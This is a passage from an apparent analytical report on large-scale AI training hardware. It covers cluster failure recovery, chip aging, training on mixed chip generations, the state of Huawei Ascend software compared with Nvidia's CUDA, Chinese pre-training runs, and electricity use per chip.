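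Epoch AI found that failures would become critical only at about 70 million GPUs, or 560 million if chips keep their checkpoints in one another's memory. That calculation compares the time between failures with the few seconds a save takes. Replacing the 2.5-second save with a 10-minute restart, which takes 240 times as long, lowers the 70 million to roughly 300,000. On these figures, saving checkpoints won't limit cluster size, but restarting all the chips can.

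The rule also assumes that failures are independent, but they often aren't. According to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), machines that have failed before are more likely to fail again, even after repair. The developers exclude those machines before large runs and report 99% effective uptime on a cluster of thousands of GPUs. Owners of old chips can therefore lower their average failure rate by excluding a small number of bad machines.

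In silent data corruption, a chip produces wrong numbers without reporting a fault. The run can continue, so the latest checkpoint may already contain the error. In one case at Meta, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, but each investigation took between several hours and several days.

### Recovering without restarting everything

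Meta's method restarts only the part of the cluster that failed. Salpekar and colleagues divided about 98,000 H100s into 12 groups of 8,192, each holding a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, the other 11 groups keep training and average their gradients without the failed group. That group restarts with a replacement chip and copies the current parameters from a healthy group. During that step it sends a gradient of zeros, so it receives the same update as the others and ends the step with identical parameters.

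Meta calculated that this raises the useful share of time from 44% to 80%. In that calculation, out of every 18 minutes, the whole cluster stops for three, runs with 11 groups for seven and runs at full strength for eight. The three minutes of stalls assume fixes that Meta had not yet tested at that scale. In the test, the cluster stalled for about three minutes when Meta shut down a group and for another 100 seconds when the group returned. With those stalls, the useful share would be about 72%.

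Partial restarts might not be enough for a cluster of 464,000 A100s. If each failure stalled the whole cluster for three minutes, it would still lose more than a third of its time. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo avoids the stall because its copies of the model don't wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* models clusters in which each chip fails once a year, about six times as often as in the Llama 3 run. The table shows the share of the cluster's time spent on useful work.

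| Recovery method | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stops until repair | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| Run continues on fewer chips after a pause | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| Eight independent copies | 98% | 94% | 80% |

At 600,000 chips, eight copies do 1.36 times as much useful work as a single run that continues on fewer chips. Most of that gain would disappear if eight copies also needed about 25% more computing, as they did in Charles and colleagues' tests of the older DiLoCo.

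Chips can also repeat some of one another's work, so that a group's results survive if the group fails. Full duplication nearly doubles the computation and memory needed, according to *Chameleon*. *SPARe* (2026) looks for the best amount of partial duplication and, in a simulation of 600,000 H100s, reports a 40 to 50% improvement in training time over checkpoints alone or checkpoints with full replication. Comparisons like these come mostly from each method's own developers. *FailBench* (2026) tests eight recovery methods under the same failures and reports that no published study had compared them on one cluster before.

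Automating restarts can also speed up recovery. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that on a cluster of newly introduced hardware, the average time to resume a job fell from 2.5 hours in March, when staff restarted jobs by hand, to under 10 minutes in July, after automation. Many failures don't require a replacement chip. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large ByteDance jobs in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures, and a 256-GPU study in which it could fix 73%.

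Operators need spare machines to cover for those under repair, and estimates of how many vary widely. Epoch AI calculates that a million-GPU cluster needs about 480 spare servers, less than half a percent of the total, if each repair takes a day. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) project in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* that 5 to 20% extra capacity is necessary. They studied Delta, an academic system in Illinois where a server can take up to 48 hours to return to service, so a commercial training cluster could probably manage with fewer spares.

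### Huawei's reliability figures

Huawei publishes reliability targets and design claims rather than failure rates. At the Hot Chips conference in 2025, Huawei presented a system with backup racks and links that resend lost data, and claimed a 100-fold increase in the mean time between failures. But on the same slide, Huawei listed an increase from one hour to one month, which would be about 700-fold. Converge Digest reports that Huawei's MindOps software aims to raise cluster availability to 99.9% from an industry average of 90%.

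*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes how Huawei moved from restarting everything to restarting single components. That work covers systems that answer users' requests, which can keep running after losing a few requests, but a synchronous training run can't lose a chip so easily. The table's figure of 16 minutes between failures for the 910C therefore uses an H100 failure rate. If Ascend chips fail twice as often, the same cluster would stop every eight minutes and have about a quarter of its time left for training.

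### Do chips fail more often as they age?

The best evidence on how age affects GPU failures comes from Titan, a US government supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs that began operating in 2013. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell et al.) describes how failures started to rise in July 2015 after a very reliable start. At the peak, Titan lost an average of 12 servers a day, and its operators eventually replaced about 9,500 GPUs.

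After the replacements, the old GPUs failed about five times as often as the new ones. A job on 4,000 servers would be expected to run for 57 hours between failures on new GPUs alone, 18.5 hours on an equal mix, and 11 hours on old GPUs alone. The gap might have been larger if the operators had not tried to replace the GPUs most likely to fail.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* traces the failures to corrosion in a small resistor on the circuit board, not to wear in the processors. GPUs that ran hotter and did more work failed more often. Titan shows that a fleet can deteriorate quickly after two or three years, but its factor of five came from one defective part and may not apply to the A100 or H100.

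Data on newer chips cover only their early years. Cui and colleagues followed Delta's A100s and similar chips for about two and a half years and found that most of the serious memory errors occurred during initial testing. A single GPU caused 99% of the worst type. Epoch AI also notes that new hardware often fails more during a break-in period. An A100 that has survived its first year may therefore be more reliable than a new chip.

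The A100 may also be more reliable than the H100. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a finding that an H100 has memory errors 3.2 times as often as an A100. Since an H100 is also 3.2 times as fast in FP16, a cluster of A100s would have about as many memory errors as an equally fast cluster of H100s, despite having more chips.

By late 2026 the oldest A100s were six years old, and there is little public data on failure rates at that age. *SSH-Net* (2026), a June study of GPU lifetimes, still used Titan's records. If six-year-old A100s failed five times as often as Llama 3's H100s, the reference run on 464,000 A100s would stop about every 80 seconds. Heat and past workload affected failure rates on Titan, but sellers of used chips may not have records of either.

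### Training on two generations at once

Companies often keep old chips when they buy new ones, so a developer may want to use both in the same run. The simplest way is to give every chip the same amount of work, but then the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones. *HeterMoE* (2025) notes that traditional training software divides work this way.

Mixing chips this way can be slower than leaving the old ones out. In a cluster with equal numbers of B200s and H100s, each B200 is 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so with equal shares of the work it sits idle 56% of the time. Each pair then does the work of two H100s, while one B200 alone would do the work of 2.3. Adding H100s with equal shares only helps if there are more than 1.3 for each B200. For A100s, the threshold is more than six.

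To avoid this, developers can divide the work in proportion to speed. With data parallelism, the B200 groups process about 70% of the text and the H100 groups 30%, and each group's gradient is weighted in the average by the amount of text it processed. With pipeline parallelism, the B200s take more of the model's layers. If a 100-layer model were split between one H100 stage and one B200 stage with equal numbers of chips, the H100s would get about 31 layers and the B200s 69. The B200 has 2.4 times the memory, so its larger share fits about as easily.

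Splitting by whole layers gets difficult in mixture-of-experts models. *HeterMoE* points out that a single layer's parameters may not fit in one GPU's memory, and large, indivisible layers are hard to balance between chips of different speeds. It assigns different components of the model to the GPUs that run them efficiently. *HexiSeq* (2026) instead divides long texts and attention heads unevenly, which works better as texts get longer because there is more work to divide.

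Other systems change how the chips are grouped. *Zorse* (Guo, 2025) allows pipeline stages of unequal size and mixes chip generations within a data-parallel group. *Tangram* (2026) plans the work for islands of GPUs, then joins the islands in a load-balanced pipeline. Guo reports that Zorse is significantly faster than earlier software for mixed clusters, but this doesn't show how much of the chips' combined speed a large run would achieve.

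In its Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, Google trained eight copies of a 2-billion-parameter model, four on each of two generations of its TPU chips. It changed the number of chips per copy to allow for the two generations' different memory sizes. The slowest copy was still 18% slower than the fastest, and Google added another 10% of random variation. The copies spent 84% of their time on useful work when they had to wait for one another and 100% when they didn't.

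When the central program merged updates as soon as one copy of the model was ready, every chip stayed busy, but the average text score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 and the image score from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for other copies raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0 without idling the chips. The experiment used only 26 billion tokens, and its copies differed in speed much less than an A100 and a B200 do.

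Google also tested adding chips for part of a run, as an owner of older hardware might do when those chips are idle. Doubling the number of model copies for half of the computation shortened the run by 25%, the most the extra chips could have saved. With ordinary data parallelism, the run took 2% longer because moving the model to the new chips and exchanging gradients with them took more time than the extra chips saved.

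In a synchronous run, adding old chips also makes failures more frequent. Adding 146,000 H100s to 64,000 B200s would double the cluster's arithmetic speed in FP16, but at Llama 3's failure rate it would cut the time between failures from 48 minutes to about 14. If every failure stopped all the chips for 10 minutes, output would rise by only about 24%, even with the work divided perfectly.

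## Software, and large models trained on Huawei and other Chinese chips

Software that leaves chips idle slows training, even in a cluster that never fails. Nvidia has developed its software since 2007, and most AI developers write their programs for it. Huawei's software is newer and less reliable. This lowers the utilization of its Ascend chips, so a training run needs more of them.

### From model to chip

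Researchers usually describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which lets them write "multiply these matrices" without knowing how a particular chip does it. Four kinds of software then turn the description into work:

- **The compiler** puts the operations in order, merges some of them and decides where their results sit in memory.
- **Kernels** are small programs that each carry out one operation on one type of chip.
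- **The runtime** works on the server's ordinary processor, called the host, and hands kernels to the chip one after another.
- **The communication library** moves partial results and gradients between chips.

A few slow kernels can hold back a whole run, because they take up far more of its time than of its arithmetic. If a share f of the operations runs at a fraction a of the chip's peak speed and the rest runs at a fraction b, overall utilization is:

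**u = 1 ÷ (f ÷ a + (1 − f) ÷ b)**

Suppose 95% of the operations run at 80% of peak speed, but the other 5% depend on a poor kernel that reaches only 8%. Overall utilization is then 55%, so the poor kernel reduces the run's speed by almost a third.

Kernels have to fit the chip's design closely. According to *ENEC* (2026), an Ascend core has one unit for multiplying matrices and two units for other work, and those two can only use data that the kernel has first copied into a small local buffer, typically 192 KB. The matrix unit multiplies blocks of 16 by 16 numbers. A matrix 40 numbers wide takes up three blocks, which have room for 48, so a sixth of the arithmetic is wasted. Splitting a model among many chips makes its matrices smaller, which makes such waste more likely.

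*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how much Huawei gained from better software. Huawei trained a mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascend chips and raised utilization from 18.9% to 30.0% without changing the hardware. It reports each gain as a percentage over the starting point, which it measured on about 4,000 chips. The table converts the gains to utilization and to the number of Ascend 910Cs that the reference run would need in FP16.

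| Software after each change | Utilization | 910Cs for the reference run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 18.9% | 407,000 |
| Recompute only selected activations and move others to host memory | 21.9% | 352,000 |
| Overlap communication with arithmetic | 24.3% | 317,000 |
| Remove delays on the host | 28.2% | 273,000 |
| Merge small kernels into larger ones | 30.0% | 257,000 |

The host delays occurred when the chip had to send information back to the host CPU and wait for instructions. Huawei reordered the work so that the chip had a long multiplication to do in the meantime. Merging kernels helps because each separate kernel takes time to start and usually writes its result to HBM for the next one to read back.

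### CUDA and CANN

Nvidia's software platform is CUDA and Huawei's is CANN. Each has its own version of every layer of the software stack, so a kernel written for one doesn't run on the other.

| | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Platform and year of introduction | CUDA, 2007 | CANN, 2019 |
| Language for writing kernels | CUDA C++ | Ascend C |
| Communication library | NCCL | HCCL |
| Frameworks | PyTorch and almost all others | PyTorch through an adapter, and Huawei's own MindSpore |
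| Tools for splitting large models | Megatron | MindSpeed, used together with Megatron |

CUDA's biggest advantage is the number of people who use it. Blablová and Rahman counted 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western hardware, so a developer who hits a problem in CUDA can usually find someone who has already solved it. Developers often describe Huawei's CANN as poorly documented and prone to crashes. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them move their training code and keep it running.

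*AcOrch* (2026) cites benchmarks in which Ascend chips ran faster under MindSpore than under PyTorch. To get that speed, a developer may have to rewrite code that already works in PyTorch.

The most recent independent account covers inference, which is using a finished model to produce answers. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes running two large models on a system of 16 Ascend 910 cards. Both models gave correct results only after engineers had patched the source code twelve times and switched off several performance features. Low-level chip faults kept recurring, so the engineers also built external software to handle them. According to the study, the hardware is capable, and most of the effort goes into getting correct results and keeping them correct. Training uses different code, so the twelve patches can't be used to estimate how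 many it would need, but such faults would do more damage in a synchronous training run.

Switching kernels can also change what a model learns. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reports an example from reinforcement learning. One step of the model's attention picks the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens. Fast kernels for this step didn't always return the same selection for the same input, and the model's performance collapsed after a few updates. A slower kernel with consistent results fixed the problem. A team that moves to another chip has to check for such effects again, even when every kernel seems to work.

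The design of the model may also need to change. *GLM-5* says that DeepSeek chose the number of attention heads in DeepSeek-V3 to suit the balance of arithmetic and memory bandwidth on Nvidia's H800, and that this number doesn't suit other hardware. Zhipu used a third fewer heads and made each one larger, which kept the amount of arithmetic in training the same but reduced the amount needed to generate text. For Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei simulated roughly 10,000 possible designs running on the Ascend 910B and trained the one with the best predicted speed. The simulated time for a training step was within about 10% of the time Huawei later measured.

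### Software support for older Nvidia chips

Older Nvidia chips have mature software, but Nvidia eventually stops updating it. CUDA 13, released in August 2025, dropped support for the V100, a training chip from 2017, and the rest of its generation. If Nvidia again waits eight years, the A100 will lose support around 2028 and the H100 around 2030.

After new versions of CUDA stop supporting a chip, it still works with the last compatible version. But new versions of frameworks gradually require newer versions of CUDA, so the chip's owners have to freeze their software or maintain their own copies of it. They also miss later improvements, and Nvidia is unlikely to do the kind of software work that sped up its B300 racks for chips it no longer sells.

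### DeepSeek's attempt to train R2

The best-known failure on Ascend chips involves DeepSeek. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use Ascend for R2, the planned successor to its R1 reasoning model. According to the report, DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems and couldn't complete a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers at its office, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. People in the industry blamed unstable chips, slow links between chips and weak software. The report gives no numbers, so it's impossible to tell how much each problem contributed.

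DeepSeek's earlier test, which put the 910C at about 60% of an H100's performance, is consistent with this. Press reports at the time described it as a test of inference. A chip can do well on a short inference test and still fail in training, where thousands of chips have to exchange data for weeks without an error that stops them all.

Like DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training, according to Blablová and Rahman.

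Public estimates of the cost of porting, which means moving existing code to the new chips, are rough. One developer reportedly put it at 50% more time and money, but that figure is hard to apply to another project without knowing whether it covers the engineers' work, the chip time or both. A team has to rewrite its kernels only once for each type of chip, so the expense matters a lot for a small run and much less for one the size of the reference run. Low utilization adds the same percentage to the chip time of every run. Zhao and colleagues measured 43.7% utilization for DeepSeek-V3 on H800s. A developer that got 30% on chips of the same peak speed would need about 46% more chip time, even with no porting work.

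### Huawei's pre-training runs

Weak chips add the most cost in pre-training, because it takes the most arithmetic and keeps all the chips busy at once. According to Blablová and Rahman, iFlytek's Spark 3.5, from January 2024, was reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware. Huawei has since published much more detail about its own models. The amounts of arithmetic below assume six operations per active parameter per token.

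| Model | Released | Chips | Parameters (active per token) | Tokens | Work (FLOP) | Reported utilization | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 8,192 Ascend, probably 910B | 135 billion (all) | 13.2 trillion | 1.1×10^25 | 52% | not given |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | May 2025 | about 6,000 Ascend, probably 910B | 718 billion (39 billion) | not given | unknown | 30% | not given |
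| openPangu-2.0-Pro | July 2026 | Ascend, number not given | 505 billion (18 billion) | 34 trillion | 3.7×10^24 | not given | not given |

#### Pangu Ultra

*Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token. The chips used to train it had 64 GB of memory each and sat in servers of eight, which matches the 910B. Each chip could send 25 GB/s to other servers, half the rate of DeepSeek's H800s.

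Much of the engineering went into shrinking the pipeline bubble. With p pipeline stages and n slices of text per update, the idle share is:

**(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)**

Huawei used 8 stages, and its reported bubble of 30% is consistent with 16 slices. It gave each chip six short blocks of layers from different parts of the model instead of one long block, so every slice passes through each chip six times. This has the same effect as multiplying n by six, and the bubble fell to 6.8%. After balancing the stages, Huawei reached 43% utilization. Merged kernels and better handling of long texts raised it to 52%. One of those kernels combines a matrix multiplication with the data transfer that follows it, cutting both into pieces so that the chip can send the first results while it computes the next.

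Huawei doesn't say how long the run took. At 52% of the 910B's FP16 peak, 8,192 chips would need about 77 days for this amount of work, plus any time lost to failures.

After post-training, Pangu Ultra scored about as well as DeepSeek-R1, which had come out three months earlier. It got 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, where R1 got 71.5%, and 66.5% against R1's 65.9% on a set of programming problems. Before post-training, it trailed the DeepSeek-V3 base model on code and mathematics. Some of the base-model scores are hard to interpret. Pangu Ultra scored 97% on one reading test where DeepSeek-V3 scored only 51%, but 61% on another where DeepSeek-V3 scored 89%. Gaps that large in both directions probably reflect how Huawei ran the tests, or overlap with the training text, more than the models' abilities.

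#### Pangu Ultra MoE

The mixture-of-experts model that followed is closer in design to most current frontier models and harder to train efficiently, partly because some experts get more work than others. It also roughly matched DeepSeek-R1, with 75.3% on GPQA Diamond, the same 70% on a 2025 mathematics competition and a slightly lower score on programming. Neither Pangu report compares its model with the best American ones. Google had reported 84% on GPQA Diamond for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025.

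Pangu Ultra MoE also allows the closest public comparison between Ascend and Nvidia chips in real training, because it has 39 billion active parameters, close to DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Pangu Ultra MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | about 6,000 Ascend chips |
| Tokens per second, whole cluster | 3.2 million | 1.46 million |
| Tokens per second per chip | about 1,540 | about 240 |
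| Reported utilization of FP16 peak | 43.7% | 30.0% |
| Implied operations per token | 280 billion | 460 billion |

DeepSeek's speed is its 14.8 trillion pre-training tokens divided by the 2.664 million GPU-hours that pre-training took. Huawei reports its cluster's speed directly. The implied operations per token assume that Huawei used 910Bs.

Each H800 did the work of about six Ascend chips, although its peak FP16 speed is only 2.6 times the 910B's. DeepSeek's use of FP8, which the 910B doesn't support, explains part of the difference. Longer training texts could also explain some of it, since attention takes more arithmetic per token in longer texts.

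The two companies' utilization figures aren't comparable because, as the last row of the table shows, Huawei counted far more operations per token than DeepSeek did for a model of almost the same size. If Huawei had counted about as many per active parameter as DeepSeek, its utilization would be about 19%. Tokens per second is the safer measure, and by that measure Ascend was much further behind than the gap between 43.7% and 30% suggests.

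#### openPangu-2.0-Pro

In July 2026 Huawei released the weights of openPangu-2.0-Pro, which it says it trained on Ascend chips. The model has 505 billion parameters and was trained on 34 trillion tokens, both well above the figures for Pangu Ultra, but it uses only 18 billion parameters per token. By the usual estimate, which is based on parameters used per token and the number of training tokens, its pre-training took about a third as much arithmetic as Pangu Ultra's and about as much as that of DeepSeek-V3 in 2024.

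Sources disagree about which chips Huawei used to train its 505B openPangu model. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) reports that Huawei used the 910B for all of pre-training. 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026), a Chinese summary of the technical report, describes software that keeps the heaviest traffic inside a CloudMatrix 384, a 910C system. Huawei may have used both. Neither account gives the number of chips, their utilization or the length of the run. At the training speed of Pangu Ultra MoE, adjusted for the new model's smaller number of active parameters, 6,000 Ascend chips would need about four months.

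The technical report does not compare the model with other companies' models, according to 智东西, and it acknowledges that the model clearly trails the best models on complex real-world software engineering. Open Source For You reports that no independent benchmark organization had verified Huawei's performance claims. Huawei executive Yu Chengdong attributed the model's modest size to a chip shortage. He said in 凤凰网's *余承东说到做到* (2026) that most of Huawei's computing power supports other Chinese companies, that Huawei keeps very little for itself, and that computing is very expensive.

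Outsiders can now check some of this, because Huawei published the training code in September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026). 李 (2026), in *华为盘古2.0，全栈开源*, repeats Huawei's claim that training on Ascend had become 30% more efficient, but gives no baseline. The reinforcement learning part builds on VERL, an existing open-source library, which Huawei's code patches for Ascend at runtime. Patching takes less work than rewriting the library, but the patches may need updating whenever VERL changes.

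#### How far the runs reach

Huawei's three runs are good evidence that thousands of Ascend chips can pre-train a large, competitive language model. Pangu Ultra also trained without the sudden jumps in prediction error that often disrupt large runs, although Huawei credits this to the model's design rather than the chips.

These runs are weak evidence about training at frontier scale. Pangu Ultra, the largest with published figures, took about a 47th of the arithmetic of the reference run and roughly a 90th of the total reported for GPT-6 Astra. openPangu-2.0-Pro took less than Pangu Ultra. Blablová and Rahman noted in 2025 that Huawei's disclosed runs used several thousand chips while frontier runs used hundreds of thousands. Failures and communication problems grow with the number of chips, and nobody has published data on how Ascend clusters handle them in a run 47 times as large as Pangu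 Ultra.

The runs also don't show that training on Ascend costs the same. Huawei has not published the cost of any of them, and it makes the chips, so it doesn't pay the market price for them. It could also assign the engineers who write CANN to fix any problems. DeepSeek's attempt with R2 failed even though it had Huawei's engineers in its office.

### Other models linked to Chinese chips

Reports about Chinese chips often mix up pre-training, post-training and inference. Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that, as of June 2026, Chinese companies widely used domestic chips for inference, but none of the country's top models was known to have been pre-trained on them. A growing number of laboratories were experimenting with moving the earlier stages to domestic chips.

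**GLM-5.** Zhipu's model, released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, that took about 6.8×10^24 FLOP, more than openPangu-2.0-Pro. Zhipu reports scores comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two of the best models of the time. The model would be the strongest on this list if it had been trained on Chinese chips, but the training sections of *GLM-5* don't identify any chip. The paper does describe work on seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei Ascend, Moore Threads and Cambricon, but that work was to run the finished model on them. On Ascend, for example, Zhipu compressed most of the parameters to 4 bits so that the model fits on a single server, and merged 13 small attention operations into one kernel. An experiment with unstable kernels in reinforcement learning compared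 versions written in CUDA, which suggests that at least that part ran on Nvidia hardware.

The Chinese delivery company Meituan reportedly trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If that is right, the run used about six times as many chips as Pangu Ultra and is by far the largest on Chinese hardware. If the accelerators were as fast as the 910C and reached 30% utilization, they could do about 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a fifth of the reference run. With chips like the 910B, the total would be half that. Shen said that no top model was known to have been trained this way, so either LongCat-2.0 didn't rank among the best or its hardware was not yet well established. Without reliable figures for tokens, utilization and duration, the run is weak evidence about efficiency.

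DeepSeek-V4's post-training on Ascend chips in 2026 reportedly used about 1,000 910Cs, about half a percent of the 192,000 that the reference run would need. Post-training on Ascend still requires working kernels for both generating text and updating parameters, so it does test the software. It doesn't test whether the chips can sustain a pre-training run a hundred times that size, and it isn't evidence that DeepSeek solved the problems it reportedly had with R2.

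Chinese companies are planning much larger clusters. Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports that JD Cloud and the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads plan a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. It also repeats Huawei's statements that its Ascend 950 SuperPoD is in large-scale commercial use and that the Ascend 960 version can support training models with up to 10 trillion parameters. None of these is a completed training run, and the number of parameters a system can hold does not measure how fast it trains them.

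### Four Huawei chips for one Nvidia chip

A leaked remark attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, puts the exchange rate at four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip. The remark is unconfirmed, and a ratio like this means little without the names of the two chips and the kind of work. Several pairings would produce something close to it:

| Huawei chip | Nvidia chip | Basis | Huawei chips per Nvidia chip |
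|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | H100 | FP16 peak | 1.3 |
| 910C | H100 | DeepSeek's 60% test | 1.7 |
| 910B | H100 | FP16 peak | 2.6 |
| 910C | B200 | FP16 peak | 3.0 |
| 910C | B200 | FP16, with 30% utilization against 40% | 4.0 |
| 950 | B200 | FP8 peak | 4.5 |
| 910B | H800 | Tokens per second in pre-training | about 6 |

A ratio of four is therefore plausible for a 910C compared with a B200 if Huawei's software achieves three quarters of the utilization that Nvidia's does. It would be too high for inference on a 910C compared with an H100, and probably too low for a 910C compared with a B200 that trains in FP8. Only the last row compares two real pre-training runs, but it combines the effects of the chips, number formats, text lengths and two teams' engineering. To separate these effects, someone would have to train the same model on both kinds of chip, with software tuned for each, and publish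 the speed per chip.

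## Electricity and power capacity

When a run needs several times as many chips, its electricity use also rises, but by a smaller factor than the chip count. An A100 is rated at 400 W and a B200 at 1,000 W, so the 7.2 A100s that replace one B200 in FP16 draw 2.9 times its power. The extra power matters mostly when the site has little to spare.

### Energy per operation

A watt is one joule per second, so dividing a chip's rated power by its peak speed gives the energy it uses per operation at full speed. The table lists this energy in picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

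| Chip | Rated power (W) | FP16 (pJ per operation) | FP8 (pJ per operation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 400 | 2.70 | 1.35 |
| A100 | 400 | 1.28 | none |
| Ascend 910B | 400 | 1.06 | none |
| Ascend 910C | 700 | 0.93 | none |
| H100 | 700 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| B200 | 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Rubin | 1,800 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Blablová and Rahman list a slightly better figure for the 910C, 1,142 billion operations per joule, or 0.88 pJ per operation. But that would require a speed of 800 TFLOP/s, and they list 752 TFLOP/s.

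Chips use energy when transistors and wires switch between 0 and 1. Each switch uses energy roughly proportional to the capacitance (how much charge the parts hold at a given voltage) times the square of the voltage. Newer processes make transistors smaller and wires shorter, which lowers the capacitance, and often allow a lower voltage. Cutting the voltage by 10% saves about 19% of the energy.

The manufacturing process explains only part of the gains in the table. TSMC makes the H100 and the B200 on the same class of process, yet the B200 uses 37% less energy per FP16 operation. One likely reason is that it spreads its work over two dies, so each can run at a lower voltage. Owners can also save energy per operation by running a chip more slowly at a lower voltage. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin* that Rubin's 2,300 W setting raises a rack's power by 20% but its speed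 by much less. Several large cloud companies and AI labs run their chips below rated power for this reason. A developer with more old chips than it can run at full power could do the same.

Shorter number formats save energy because a multiplier combines every bit of one number's significand with every bit of the other's. Counting the implicit leading 1, the significand has eight bits in BF16, four in FP8 and two in FP4, so one multiplication takes 64, 16 or 4 one-bit products. A chip saves less energy than these counts suggest because it also has to add up the results and move the numbers.

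In real training the saving is smaller still. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) estimates the electricity used to train a 175-billion-parameter model on 128 H100s, including servers, network and cooling. Each token took 3.63 joules in BF16 and 2.46 in FP8, a saving of 32% instead of the 50% that peak speeds imply. The chips reached 54% of their peak speed in BF16 but only 39.5% in FP8. Better software also saves electricity. A year of Nvidia updates raised BF16 utilization on the same test from 34% to 54%, which cut the energy per token by more than a third if the chips' power draw stayed the same.

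### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

A long wire holds more charge than a short one, so sending a bit farther takes more energy. Engineers commonly estimate that reading from HBM takes around 4 pJ per bit, or about 64 pJ for a 16-bit number. An H100 could do about 90 FP16 operations with that energy. Optical links use even more. Chu and colleagues put the power draw of an 800 Gbit/s optical transceiver, which converts electrical signals to light and back, at 16 to 17 W. A link needs one at each end, so with both directions full it uses about 20 pJ per bit. That is about 330 pJ for a 16-bit number, enough for more than 450 FP16 operations on an H100.

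The energy used to move data stays manageable in pretraining because large matrix multiplications reuse each number many times after fetching it. Transceivers account for little of a typical cluster's electricity use. Chu and colleagues estimate that a design that cuts transceiver power by about 70% would save only about 1% of a Rubin cluster's electricity. Clusters of weaker chips tend to use more energy for both data movement and transceivers, because they exchange more data for the same arithmetic and need more links to do it.

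Huawei plans to shorten the wires in its chips by stacking logic dies on top of one another. Some signals then travel a short distance vertically instead of crossing the die, so they need fewer of the small amplifiers that long wires require, according to Epoch AI. Huawei reports that stacking cut the power use of its 2026 phone chip by 41%. The first Ascend chip to use the method is due in 2030.

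### The reference run at rated chip power

Each figure is the FP16 chip count for the reference run multiplied by the chip's rated power. The figures cover only the chips and their memory.

| Chip | Chips needed | Power (MW) | Energy over 100 days (GWh) | Bill at 8 cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 464,000 | 185 | 445 | $36 million |
| Ascend 910C | 192,000 | 135 | 323 | $26 million |
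| H100 | 146,000 | 102 | 246 | $20 million |
| B200 | 64,000 | 64 | 154 | $12 million |

Electricity for the A100s costs only about $23 million more than for the B200s. If the B200s train in FP8 at the same 40% utilization, they need 32 MW and the difference grows to about $29 million.

Rated power somewhat overstates the energy a run uses, since chips don't draw their maximum all the time. It is still the right number for planning power capacity, because the site has to supply the peak. Chips keep drawing power while they wait for data, so a cluster with poor software uses more energy for the same run.

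The gap in real runs can therefore be much wider than in the table. Based on rated power and the tokens each chip processed per second, training used about 0.45 joules per token for DeepSeek-V3 on H800s and about 1.67 for Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, assuming Huawei used 910Bs. The ratio is 3.7, while peak FP16 speeds would give only 1.5.

### From the chip to the site

A server also powers ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans, and loses some power converting voltages. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* lists a maximum power of 10.2 kW for Nvidia's server with eight H200s, which have the same rated power as H100s. That is 1.28 kW per chip, including 0.7 kW for the chip itself. Network switches add about 0.05 kW per chip.

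The building then needs power for cooling and for its own electrical losses. Operators measure this with power usage effectiveness (PUE):

**PUE = power entering the site ÷ power reaching the computing equipment**

A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. ChinaTalk cites company averages of 1.08 for Meta, 1.10 for Google, 1.15 for Amazon and 1.18 for Microsoft, and uses 1.11 for a large new site. At that PUE, an H100 needs about 1.47 kW from the grid, roughly twice its rated power.

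Two other estimates are similar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s, at about 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip. Patel and Nishball's energy per token implies about 1.8 kW per H100, which is higher partly because they assume a typical rented data center, where cooling is less efficient.

The next table applies the same steps to each chip. It assumes that the ratio of server power to chip power is the same for the A100 as for the H100. The 910C row uses the CloudMatrix 384's system power and the same PUE.

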